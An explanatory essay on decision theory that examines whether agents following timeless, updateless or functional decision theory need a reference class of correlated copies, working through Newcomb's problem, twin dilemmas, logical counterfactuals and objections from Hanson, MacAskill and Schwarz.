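# Does an agent reasoning about its own algorithm need a reference class of correlated copies?

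## The question and the theories behind it

Under several theories of rational choice, an agent should choose as though it settled the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. The question is whether such an agent must start from a reference class of correlated copies, meaning a set of computations or agents that it assumes in advance will give the same output as its own or a correlated one. The alternative is that it can infer its links to the rest of the world by ordinary reasoning about logical facts, which are truths settled by mathematics or a program's code alone.

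The economist Robin Hanson pressed this question in October 2009, in an online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. Yudkowsky and Dai had each proposed a theory in which an agent reasons about its own algorithm. They were trying to improve on two older theories, which give opposite advice in two puzzles.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, and may take box B alone or both boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has already put the million in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, or left B empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky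 and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which 99 percent of her past predictions were right.

The second puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma played against a twin. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the simplest version of the puzzle, the players are copies of one deterministic program, running in separate rooms on identical inputs. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

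The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. With these sums even the agent's payoffs coincide:

| | B is full / the twin cooperates | B is empty / the twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone / cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both / defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both of the older theories tell the agent to maximize expected utility. For each act *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome if it does *a*, and adds up the results:

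EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o*, if *a*) × U(*o*)

The theories part ways over the word "if".

Under causal decision theory (CDT), this is a question about effects. The agent imagines changing its act and everything the act causes, while holding the rest of the world fixed. The act doesn't affect what is in box B, so the agent's probability that B is full, *p*, is the same whichever act it considers. Taking B alone is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The same calculation works for the twin, with *p* as the probability that she cooperates. She chooses in another room, where the agent cannot influence her, so defecting adds $1,000 whatever she does. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes and defecting.

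In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" expresses ordinary conditional probability, so the agent asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had done *a*. Given that the agent takes B alone, B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that it takes both, B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is $11,000. An agent facing an exact twin can infer with certainty that the twin makes the same choice, so it compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting. EDT recommends taking B alone and cooperating with the twin.

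People who follow EDT leave with the million, and people who follow CDT usually leave with a thousand. Causal theorists don't accept this as a refutation. According to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), they reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, much as a powerful being might pay people to believe that the sky is green.

Nor is EDT an obvious winner, because there are cases in which managing the news looks foolish. Yudkowsky's example has a population in which 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are fifty, against 10 percent of those who don't chew. It turns out that gum is good for the throat. A gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among carriers, 89 percent of chewers die and 99 percent of abstainers; among everyone else the figures are 8 and 11 percent. A person of either type should chew. But chewing is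 evidence of having the gene, so the simplest form of EDT tells the agent to abstain, at some cost to its health, in order to avoid bad news that abstaining cannot alter. (Some evidential theorists argue that their theory, properly applied, permits the gum. The same argument leads them to take both boxes.)

Causal theorists have generally treated the chewing-gum problem and Newcomb's problem as two versions of the same problem. Yudkowsky distinguishes them with a test that uses only causal reasoning. If a CDT agent can bind itself before the predictor makes her prediction, it will commit to taking only box B, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. The same agent will refuse to commit to never chewing gum, because no commitment changes its genes. The predictor's behavior depends on how the agent decides, while the gene's presence does not. A theory that took account of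 the agent's link to the predictor but ignored its link to the gene would take only box B and chew the gum. Neither CDT nor EDT (in its simplest form) does both. Such a theory would need a general way to tell which links are of the first kind, and this is difficult to provide.

### Supposing an output one will not give

A deterministic program's code and input determine its output. If an agent is such a program, there is already a fact about which box or boxes it will take, but the agent doesn't necessarily know it.

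Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a multiplication problem. Someone learns from a trustworthy source that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168, and has no time to work it out. Arithmetic determines that the first number is right, but a person who has to bet must still give each number some probability, and about one half each seems sensible. Yudkowsky then offers the person two gambles. In the first, they are shot if the answer is 669,186. In the second, they are shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Any sensible person would choose the first, which shows that they give 669,186 a probability below 15/16. A long enough series of such choices would show that the probability is close to one half.

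This condition is logical uncertainty, which means not knowing a logical fact because one has not computed or proved it. It differs from uncertainty about dice, where someone who knew the full physical state of a die in mid-air could learn nothing more about the throw from events elsewhere. In contrast, a person can inspect every transistor in a pocket calculator, still not know which digits it will display, and find out by asking a colleague who has done the sum on paper.

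An agent that is still deciding is in the same position toward its own program. It may be able to read its source code, but it learns what the code returns by running it, which is what it does when it deliberates. Yudkowsky notes that even a confident guess about the result is not knowledge as long as the agent grants some tiny chance that further thought will change its answer.

To compare its options, though, the agent has to suppose each of them in turn, and all but one of these suppositions are logically impossible. If the program in fact returns "take B alone", it returns "take both" on the same input in no possible world, just as 6,288 + 1,048 equals 7,336 in every possible world. A claim about what would be true if a logical fact were different is called a logical counterfactual, or, among philosophers, a "counterpossible". Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible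 Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their own environments needs such claims, and they examine two ways of making them exact, one based on graphs and the other on a search for proofs.

CDT has the same problem even though it considers only physical acts. When a CDT agent tells itself "even if my twin cooperates, I gain by defecting", it imagines one program returning two different outputs on the same input. Yudkowsky concedes that his own theory also has the agent imagine impossible worlds. He claims the difference is that his agent doesn't know, while deliberating, which of them are impossible, whereas the CDT agent could see the contradiction at once if it looked. The advantage therefore lies in which suppositions the agent rejects. This leaves open how much else should change along with the output in the suppositions it keeps.

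Experiment won't settle the question either. The agent observes only the consequences of the act it performs, and CDT, EDT and Yudkowsky's theory can each account for those consequences, since they differ about the acts it did not perform.

### Three theories that choose an output

Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in a short post of August 2009, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and at length the following year. His one-sentence version tells the agent to "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", including everywhere else that computation is run or simulated. In Newcomb's problem the computation runs twice, once in the agent and once in the predictor's simulation of the agent. The agent supposes that the computation returns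 "take B alone" in both places, concludes that it would get the million, and takes B alone. Yudkowsky represents this reasoning with a causal graph that has an added node for the computation's output. In the chewing-gum problem, the gene for throat abscesses does not depend on the computation's output, so the agent treats the gene as fixed and chews the gum.

The post was a follow-up to one by Wei Dai, a programmer who had grown tired of waiting for Yudkowsky to publish. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first stated what became updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S and an input X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The agent chooses what S returns on X. It regards the universe as a program that runs S, predicts how that program would probably run for each possible output, and returns the output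 with the highest expected utility. If it is unsure which program the universe is, it considers several, and it does not exclude any merely because its observations seem to rule them out, which is why the theory is called updateless. Suppose an agent has $100 and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads she asks the agent for the $100; on tails she pays it $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. An agent whose program returns "pay" ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one whose program returns "refuse" ends up with $100 either way. The UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when it could keep its money. In later versions of UDT, the agent selects a whole policy, a rule that assigns an output to every input it might receive. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat policy selection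 and logical counterfactuals as the two recent insights most worth pursuing.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the most recent of the three theories and the one academic philosophers are most likely to know. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares presented it in 2017 as a rival to CDT and EDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both depends on that function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. It holds between two working calculators that add the same numbers, but not between the colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink, since changing the color of one would leave the other pink. When an FDT agent considers a different output, it supposes that everything that subjunctively depends on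 that output changes too, and it holds everything else fixed.

All three theories require the agent to know what depends on what, but none originally gave a full account of how the agent finds out. The dispute about reference classes is about how to fill this gap. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences of each output. Yudkowsky declined to specify where the probabilities of uncertain computations come from and wrote that asking a human mathematician would do for the moment. In FDT, the agent is given the structure of dependence along with its other beliefs, and in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares called discovering that structure perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

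### Two ways to fill the gap

On one view, the agent does need a reference class. Before it weighs its options, it lists the things that run its computation: itself, the twin in the other room, and the model in the predictor's head. To evaluate "cooperate", it sets every item on the list to "cooperate" at once and traces the physical results, and then it does the same for "defect". The list is the reference class, so the agent needs a standard for membership before it starts deliberating.

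In the other answer, the agent supposes a single logical fact, such as "this program, on this input, returns *cooperate*", and infers what follows from it and everything else the agent knows. The agent knows that the machine next door runs the same program on the same input, so it infers that the machine also returns *cooperate*. It reaches this conclusion as it would any other about the world, without having to sort things into copies and non-copies. It does need a method of inference that gives sensible results when its own choice will make the supposition false.

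The answers agree for an exact twin, but they can differ when the other program is merely related to the agent's. Dai gives the example of a program that never calls S but runs a different subroutine, S′, which returns the same output as S on every input. He also describes a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output, and one that matches S on a subset of inputs. With a list, somebody has to decide whether each of these subroutines counts as the agent's computation. The first-bit subroutine is hard to classify because its output often differs from S's. Inference avoids that decision, but the agent has to discover how the subroutines relate to S. An agent too weak to prove or guess that S′ matches S will reason as though the two were unconnected.

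Dai's post contains both ideas, a few paragraphs apart. In one passage, the agent searches for instances by finding each point where the program that represents the universe calls S with input X. In another, Dai writes about the "logical consequences" of an output, which extend to programs that contain no call to S. He did not treat the two descriptions as competitors at that stage.

### Other things called a reference class

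The phrase has two older uses, and both can mislead here.

In statistics, a reference class is the population whose frequencies we use to assign a probability to a single case. The standard puzzle is which class to use when a case belongs to more than one. In the gum example, a chewer who tests negative for the gene belongs both to the class of chewers, 90 percent of whom die young, and to the class of chewers without the gene, 8 percent of whom do. The members of such a class need not act alike, and one member's decision to give up gum does not affect the others.

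The term "reference class" is also used in reasoning about which observer one is, often called anthropic reasoning. There it means the set of observers from which one treats oneself as randomly drawn. If ten people wake in rooms that look identical from the inside, and nine of the rooms have doors painted red on the outside, a person who reasons this way assigns a 90% probability to her own door being red. People who use this method disagree about who belongs in the set, such as whether to include animals or people not yet born.

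That is a question about one's location, and a player in the twin's dilemma may have no doubts about hers. We can suppose that each player has a different number on her wall, hidden until the two programs have fixed their choices and then shown to both players. Each then knows which of the two she is, but she can't tell from the number whether the other's choice is correlated with her own.

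## The case for a class: one computation with many instances

The best argument for a class of instances starts with calculators, which make no decisions. A factory on Earth builds two, sets both to multiply 123 by 456, and ships one to Mars and the other to Venus. An engineer inspects every part of both before they leave but doesn't do the multiplication. Later she hears that the calculator on Mars is showing 56,088. She can then conclude that the one on Venus is showing 56,088 too, even before light could have traveled from one planet to the other. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that a reasoner needs some way to represent one computation with several instances.

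### An extra node for the answer

The engineer's inference seems to break a rule about causes. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to the computer scientist Gary Drescher, by comparing the calculators with two envelopes. Someone writes a letter, photocopies it, and sends sealed copies to Mars and Venus. A person who hasn't read the letter can find out what is in the Venus envelope by opening the one on Mars, but a person who has read the original learns nothing new by doing so.

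The rule concerns causal graphs, in which each node stands for a fact and arrows run from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed most of the standard theory of these graphs. Suppose neither of two facts causes the other, we know all their common causes, and we have observed none of their common effects. Then learning about one fact must not change our probability for the other. The known causes "screen off" each fact from the other.

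The engineer knows everything about the calculators' common physical causes, so learning what the Mars calculator displays should not change what she expects on Venus. It does change what she expects, so her graph must lack a common cause that she hasn't observed. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. The display on Mars is evidence about the result, and the result determines what she should expect on Venus.

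In 2010 Yudkowsky made the point with bets on two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that both multiply 678 by 987. The engineer gives 669,186 and 669,168 a probability of one half each. If the displays were independent, there would be a one in four chance that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second, and a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25. She wouldn't pay ten cents for it. But she would happily pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168, because one of these is certain to happen. If the displays were independent, that ticket would be worth less than $1.60.

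The extra node also makes sense when the machines are unreliable. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, we infer that the third is probably wrong. We treat the three displays as evidence about a single result, much as we would three thermometers in one room.

Yudkowsky claims only that our uncertainty about a product follows the same rules as our uncertainty about a physical cause, which doesn't require numbers to exert a force on calculators. A reasoner who saw every consequence of its beliefs would already know the product and could leave the node out. Any other reasoner needs the node or something that serves the same purpose, whatever it thinks about Newcomb's problem.

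### Surgery on the output of a decision

Yudkowsky moves from multiplication to choice by imagining Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy, play it the recorded instructions that Andy will hear, and put the million in box B if the copy takes only that box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m.

An observer who has examined Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., but can't work out what he will do, is in the engineer's position. She can't predict either choice, yet she knows that the two will match. Her graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, and two paths lead from it to his payoff:

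- output of the computation → copy's choice → contents of box B → payoff
- output of the computation → Andy's choice at 8 a.m. → payoff

Yudkowsky argues that Andy should use the same graph when he thinks about himself. He contrasts Andy with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. When another player takes only box B, Bob is confident that the box is full. On his own turn, he switches to a graph in which his choice has no connection with the box, and it isn't clear why he should be a special case. The switch can also cost him money. Suppose the box was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob assigns a 63 percent chance to its being full now, whatever he chooses. He will then prefer a button that takes both boxes and stakes $100, at five for one, on box B being full. The predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes, so the box is empty and he loses the stake.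 Bob can avoid this by first predicting his own choice and then revising his probability, but Andy doesn't need the extra step.

Someone could accept this graph as a description of the world and still choose as a causal decision theorist does, so TDT adds a rule for choosing.

1. The agent takes as given the starting state of its computation, including its goals. If a gene has given it a taste for gum, for example, the taste is already part of that state.
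2. It sets the output node to one of the available outputs and cuts the node's links to its causes. (The cut also stops it from reasoning backward from a choice to reasons that would have justified it, a problem that returns with proof-based agents.)
3. It recomputes everything that the output affects, which in Andy's case means his own choice, the copy's choice, the contents of the box and the payoff.
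4. It does the same for each of the other outputs, and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

In the notation used earlier for expected utility, the rule is to maximize

EU(*a*) = Σ P(this computation yields *a* □→ *o* | rest of universe) × U(*o*)

The symbol □→ stands for the surgery, so the probability is of outcome *o* after the agent sets the node to *a*. "This computation" is the one evaluating the formula. CDT's formula is almost identical, but the surgery is on the physical act. Setting Andy's choice at 8 a.m. does not change the copy's choice, so the box stays the same too.

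If the copy is perfect, Andy compares $1,000,000 for taking only box B with $1,000 for taking both boxes. If the prediction instead matches his choice with probability *q*, whichever choice he makes, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*) + $1,000. Taking only box B is worth more whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. At 99 percent, the amounts are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT gives.

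The recomputing in step 3 extends even to facts the agent has already observed. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a hitchhiker dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $100 when they arrive. Once in the city, a follower of CDT or EDT has nothing to gain by paying, so the driver foresees that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert. Because TDT has an arrow from the output of the hitchhiker's computation to her judgment, a hitchhiker who follows TDT evaluates "don't pay" by imagining that she left him behind, although he can see that she didn't. He therefore pays, and the driver, who foresees this, takes him to the city.

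TDT's one-sentence summary explicitly relies on such arrows. The agent is to choose as though it controlled its computation's output, "including the output of all other instantiations and simulations of that computation". Those instantiations and simulations are a reference class, and in the graph they are the children of the output node.

Drescher wondered whether TDT just assumes the desired answer by changing the other instances whenever the agent's own output changes. Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* by returning to the calculators. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns that the predictor's act correlates with its own, that the predictor has already acted, and that neither act causes the other. The agent can also inspect its own source code without finding anything that screens off the correlation. Under the rules for causal graphs, the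 two acts must then have an unobserved common parent, and the output of the agent's computation is the obvious candidate. Yudkowsky invited readers to produce another graph that fits the same facts.

This reply is good when the agent knows all of these things. But the argument infers a shared node from a correlation that is already known, so an agent can't use it to find out which correlations exist.

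### The same structure in functional decision theory

FDT keeps the surgery and describes more generally what belongs below the node. The node now represents the output of a mathematical function from the agent's beliefs, goals and observations to an act. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the change with the distinction between types and tokens. If the word "box" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, its own act here and now, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the type.

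Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a shared origin. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators on opposite sides of the universe, both displays would still depend on the same sum. Nor does it require a shared design. The predictor in Newcomb's problem may use notes or a mental model instead of running the agent's decision function. As long as these represent the function accurately, the agent in effect has a twin inside her head. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written something else if the calculation had come out differently.

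Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion to show why mere correlation should be treated differently from a shared computation. The smoking lesion is another form of the chewing-gum problem. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 percent of them a fatal cancer, which only 1 percent of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, while avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Replacing "takes both boxes" with "smokes" and "box B is empty" with "dies of cancer" turns the table of probabilities for Newcomb's problem into a table for this one. An EDT agent can reuse its table and a CDT agent can reuse its graph, so each treats the two problems alike. An FDT agent has to draw a new graph, because the prediction depends on its decision function and the cancer does not, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in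 the smoking lesion.

The probabilities are the same in both puzzles, so the FDT agent treats the two differently only because the arrows differ.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider the smoking lesion a confused example, since the agent has to be ignorant of its own desires, and they prefer a blackmail case without this problem. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor learns whether the rumor is true, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 exactly when either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this. An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying is proof that there are no termites. For an FDT agent, whether the letter arrives depends on her decision function, but whether there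 are termites doesn't. An agent disposed to pay is just as likely to have termites as one disposed to refuse, and loses $1,000 whenever there are none, so the FDT agent refuses. To represent this case in a single graph, the letter has to be downstream of the node for the decision function, and the termites must not be.

The rule for choosing is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

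*P* contains the agent's probabilities, *G* is the graph, *x* is what the agent has observed, V is the utility of the outcome, and "do" is Pearl's symbol for surgery. The FDT term inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output the agent is now computing. The agent doesn't need to know this output in advance. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain an accurate description of itself in this way.

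Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote down a rule that didn't use a graph. It used an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and return the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true. For example, it would give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false, or the probability that box B contains the million if the agent's function returned "take both". They didn't know how to define the operator, so they settled for a rule that gives the agent a graph. This second rule assumes the agent already knows what depends on its output, which the first would have let it infer.

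They wrote that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT was the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning from logically impossible suppositions. They considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function, which is logically possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the function the agent actually uses. For her prediction to stay accurate, the agent would have to imagine her predicting as if that function behaved like the substitute, so it would again be reasoning from an impossible supposition.

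Yudkowsky and Soares saw the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is presumably a contradiction. People can also often tell when someone is predicting them. These are reasons to think that usable methods exist, but they don't provide one. An agent without a graph would still need an explanation of how people recognize a predictor.

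### Which processes belong below the node

CDT also takes a graph as given, but this is a bigger problem for FDT. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, as of 2017 nobody had done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and it wasn't clear that Pearl's framework could be made to do it.

Yudkowsky gives some partial rules. If two computations provably have the same output, he puts them under one node, even when they work differently. The young Gauss, told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, is supposed to have used a shortcut to see at once that the answer was 5,050. A predictor might similarly leave out every thought that provably makes no difference to Andy's choice. If a prediction is reliable but not provably the same as Andy's choice, Yudkowsky draws an arrow to it from Andy's node and includes a probability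 of error. He called his reasoning for this arrow "somewhat ad-hoc" and doubted that such graphs were suited to uncertainty about related mathematical claims.

The rules help less when the inputs differ. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by three", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has a single fixed output. He warns that confusing the two could lead to paradox. But in his treatment of the chewing-gum problem, Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, Norman asks whether Norman should, and the two computations share a node because they become the same once we replace both names with "I". That is sensible, but someone has to decide that the names don't matter and that some other difference between Mary and Norman would. Drescher's restatement of TDT, in a comment on Yudkowsky's reply to him, requires a similar judgment. In it, the consequences of an act flow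 from a "suitably-specified" computation, wherever something physical "approximately" implements it. Neither he nor Yudkowsky explains what makes a specification suitable, and one can split a physical agent into program and data in many ways.

The choice can reverse the theory's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who must each decide whether to spend $1,000 on getting to a voting booth. Each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. The agents know that they all follow FDT, so each concludes that the others will decide as she does. Voting is then worth $999,000 and staying home is worth nothing. But suppose one of them thinks that only four of the others share her decision function and expects the remaining five to stay home. Voting would then lose her $1,000. Her theory and the payoffs are the same, but her view of who belongs below the node is different. Yudkowsky and Soares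 don't describe the ten as copies of one another, so she can't settle the question by checking whether their programs are identical.

Yudkowsky acknowledged the gap from the start. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he listed what his account of generating the graphs left out, including computations whose correlation is uncertain and computations that reason about others without simulating them. He added that in philosophical puzzles the story supplies the structure. In his reply to Drescher he conceded that known algorithms could learn only small causal networks from data and that logical uncertainty would make the task much harder, so for the time being a human would have to draw the graph.

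The reference class comes in at this stage, before any surgery. The calculator example shows that such a class sometimes needs more than one member. But in that example, the engineer had inspected both machines and could see that each was about to multiply 123 by 456. Neither TDT nor FDT includes a procedure for an agent to establish that it and a predictor are about to perform the same computation.

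## The objection that no physical agent runs a single program

The engineer could compare her two calculators because their makers had designed them to multiply and everyone agreed on what the keys and digits meant, but brains have no such agreed interpretation. In October 2009 Hanson objected that an agent can't work out what to do by asking which program it runs and where else that program runs, because no physical object has a unique program.

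We can describe an object as a program running on some data, but we can draw the line between the two in many places. At one extreme, the program is the laws of physics and the data is the arrangement of the object's particles and fields, so every object runs the same program. At the other extreme, the object's complete physical state is the program and there is no data, so two objects run the same program only if their states are identical. There are an astronomical number of divisions in between.

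Yudkowsky's summaries of TDT distinguish an agent's computation from its input and its initial state, as if there were only one way to do so. Hanson pointed out that if there are many ways, the theory can make many recommendations. An agent that regards the laws of physics as its program might choose as if it controlled every physical object, while one that regards its exact state as its program would choose as if it controlled only itself.

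### One dilemma, two ways to divide the players

Suppose two machines play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. They have the same decision routine, but the first machine's settings file gives a caution level of 6 and the second's gives 7. The routine uses this number, and neither machine knows whether a difference of one will affect its move.

The first machine can treat the routine as its program and the settings as data. The second machine then runs the same program, so the first supposes that both moves change together. But the first machine can just as well treat the settings as part of the program. The second then runs a different program, so the first holds the second's move fixed while considering its own, and assigns some probability *p* to the second cooperating.

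| The first machine's program | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routine alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Cooperate |
| The routine and its settings | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 | Defect |

The machines, the payoffs and the rule for choosing are the same in both rows. An engineer could move the number from the file into the routine's code without changing what either machine does.

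Yudkowsky's distinction between an algorithm and a computation seems to support the second row, since the same routine with a different setting is a different computation. But he put Mary's decision about chewing gum under the same node as Norman's, although each was reasoning about a different person. If a difference in names doesn't matter, the machines need a way to tell whether a difference in caution matters.

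Dai offered a similar case during the exchange, when Yudkowsky asked for an example in which it matters which computation he takes himself to be. Two players run the same program on different data, and one of them wonders whether to think of itself as controlling both moves. Dai added that he wouldn't need to answer this if he knew how to infer his opponent's decision from his own. Yudkowsky appealed to this kind of inference in answering Hanson.

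### Two calculators and the US economy

Ten years later, William MacAskill (2019) raised a related objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

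MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. Whether a predictor has run an agent's algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and the agent should take one box if the predictor has run it but both boxes if she has run something else. Later statements of FDT face this objection too. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain subjunctive dependence in terms of multiple implementations of the same mathematical function, so they also need to know when a process implements a function.

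I think the calculators are a weaker example than they look.

Someone who learns that the first displays 56,088 can tell that the second displays −56,088, whatever the sign means in either country. FDT needs the two displays to vary together, and they do under both interpretations. Similarly, a predictor who wrote "2" for one-boxing and "1" for two-boxing would be just as reliable.

MacAskill's next objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a single physical process may run many algorithms at once. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and one process may have many such mappings. Suppose some part of the US economy happened to match the algorithm of an agent facing Newcomb's problem. To consider what would happen if its algorithm returned "take both", the agent would have to imagine a different economy as well as a different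 prediction. The change in the economy could easily outweigh the million dollars, although it has nothing to do with the choice.

MacAskill also argues that most predictors wouldn't need to run the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could rely only on where the agent comes from. Or she could paint the transparent box green because she knows that green is the agent's favorite color. FDT would presumably treat these links as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes. Abram Demski, who researches these theories, suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this result. MacAskill answers that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

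Defenders of FDT have a reasonable reply, because the chewing-gum problem gives them a reason to care about the predictor's method. Committing to one box doesn't make an agent Scottish, just as committing to chewing gum doesn't give an agent a gene. But this reply requires a line between predictors and other correlated processes, which MacAskill doubts anyone can draw. He describes a physical process that gives some people a tendency to take one box and also causes the money to be in box B. Since no one is predicting anything, FDT recommends taking both boxes. But if the money is there because an onlooker examined the process, saw that it would lead the player to take one box, and put the money in, FDT presumably recommends taking one box.

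We can then make the onlooker less and less sophisticated, until she has no idea what she is doing and merely passes on the effect of the process. At some point the advice must flip. A flip isn't strange in itself, since any theory that compares two sums changes its advice when one overtakes the other. But this flip can happen while the payoffs and the strength of the correlation stay the same, because a tiny physical difference has turned a mere cause into an instance of the agent's algorithm.

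### Every agent that follows the theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that FDT makes the reference class too large. The piece includes parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. On his reading, an FDT agent evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommends it in the problem the agent faces. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, every FDT agent in history who faced the problem would take both.

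His example is a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that children would make his life miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born.

Suppose, for illustration, that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 90, and never existing 0, and let *q* be the probability that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommends having children, the man exists and is miserable, which is worth 90. If it recommends against having them, he exists only if his father decided on some other basis, so the expected value is 100 × (1 − *q*). FDT therefore recommends having children whenever *q* is above 0.1. CDT treats his existence as settled and recommends against having children, so following it gives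 him 100 instead of 90.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula is narrower than this reading. Its node represents the output of FDT given particular beliefs, a particular graph and particular observations, and a father is unlikely to share all of these with his son. On the strictest interpretation, the node doesn't cover the father's decision, so the man needn't have children. But that interpretation also excludes many of the agents that the theory is supposed to coordinate. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares never specify that their ten voters have identical beliefs. A standard loose enough to cover the voters may also cover the father.

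Schwarz asks a similar question about other decisions. Suppose FDT recommends one act in a first problem and another act in a second. When an agent imagines FDT recommending a different act in the first problem, may it hold the recommendation in the second fixed? If not, FDT could favor an act because of the benefits of choosing differently in some unrelated problem.

He also wonders why the supposition has to be about FDT. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is not a mathematical falsehood, since there are possible agents who choose A. This avoids the impossible supposition, but it doesn't determine who else is of the same kind. An agent facing its twin still has to decide whether to hold fixed that the twin is a different person or that the twin is the same kind of agent.

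### Candidates for a standard of sameness

A defender of the class could answer these objections by stating when two processes count as the same. Identical source code is the easiest standard to check, because a machine can compare two files character by character. But it is so strict that two programs fail it if they differ in the name of one variable. Dai's subroutine S′ also fails it, even though it always returns the same output as S. The standard also doesn't help with the two machines with different caution levels, whose routines have identical code but different settings.

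Under a more generous standard, two programs count as the same if they compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Bubble sort and quicksort order a list by different methods, but they pass this test. This standard is also closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, since their node represents the output of a function.

No procedure can apply this standard to every program. This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Rice published in 1953. Given any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then, if M finishes, does whatever S does. The new program computes the same function as S only if M finishes. We could therefore use a procedure that always recognized a match with S to determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that.

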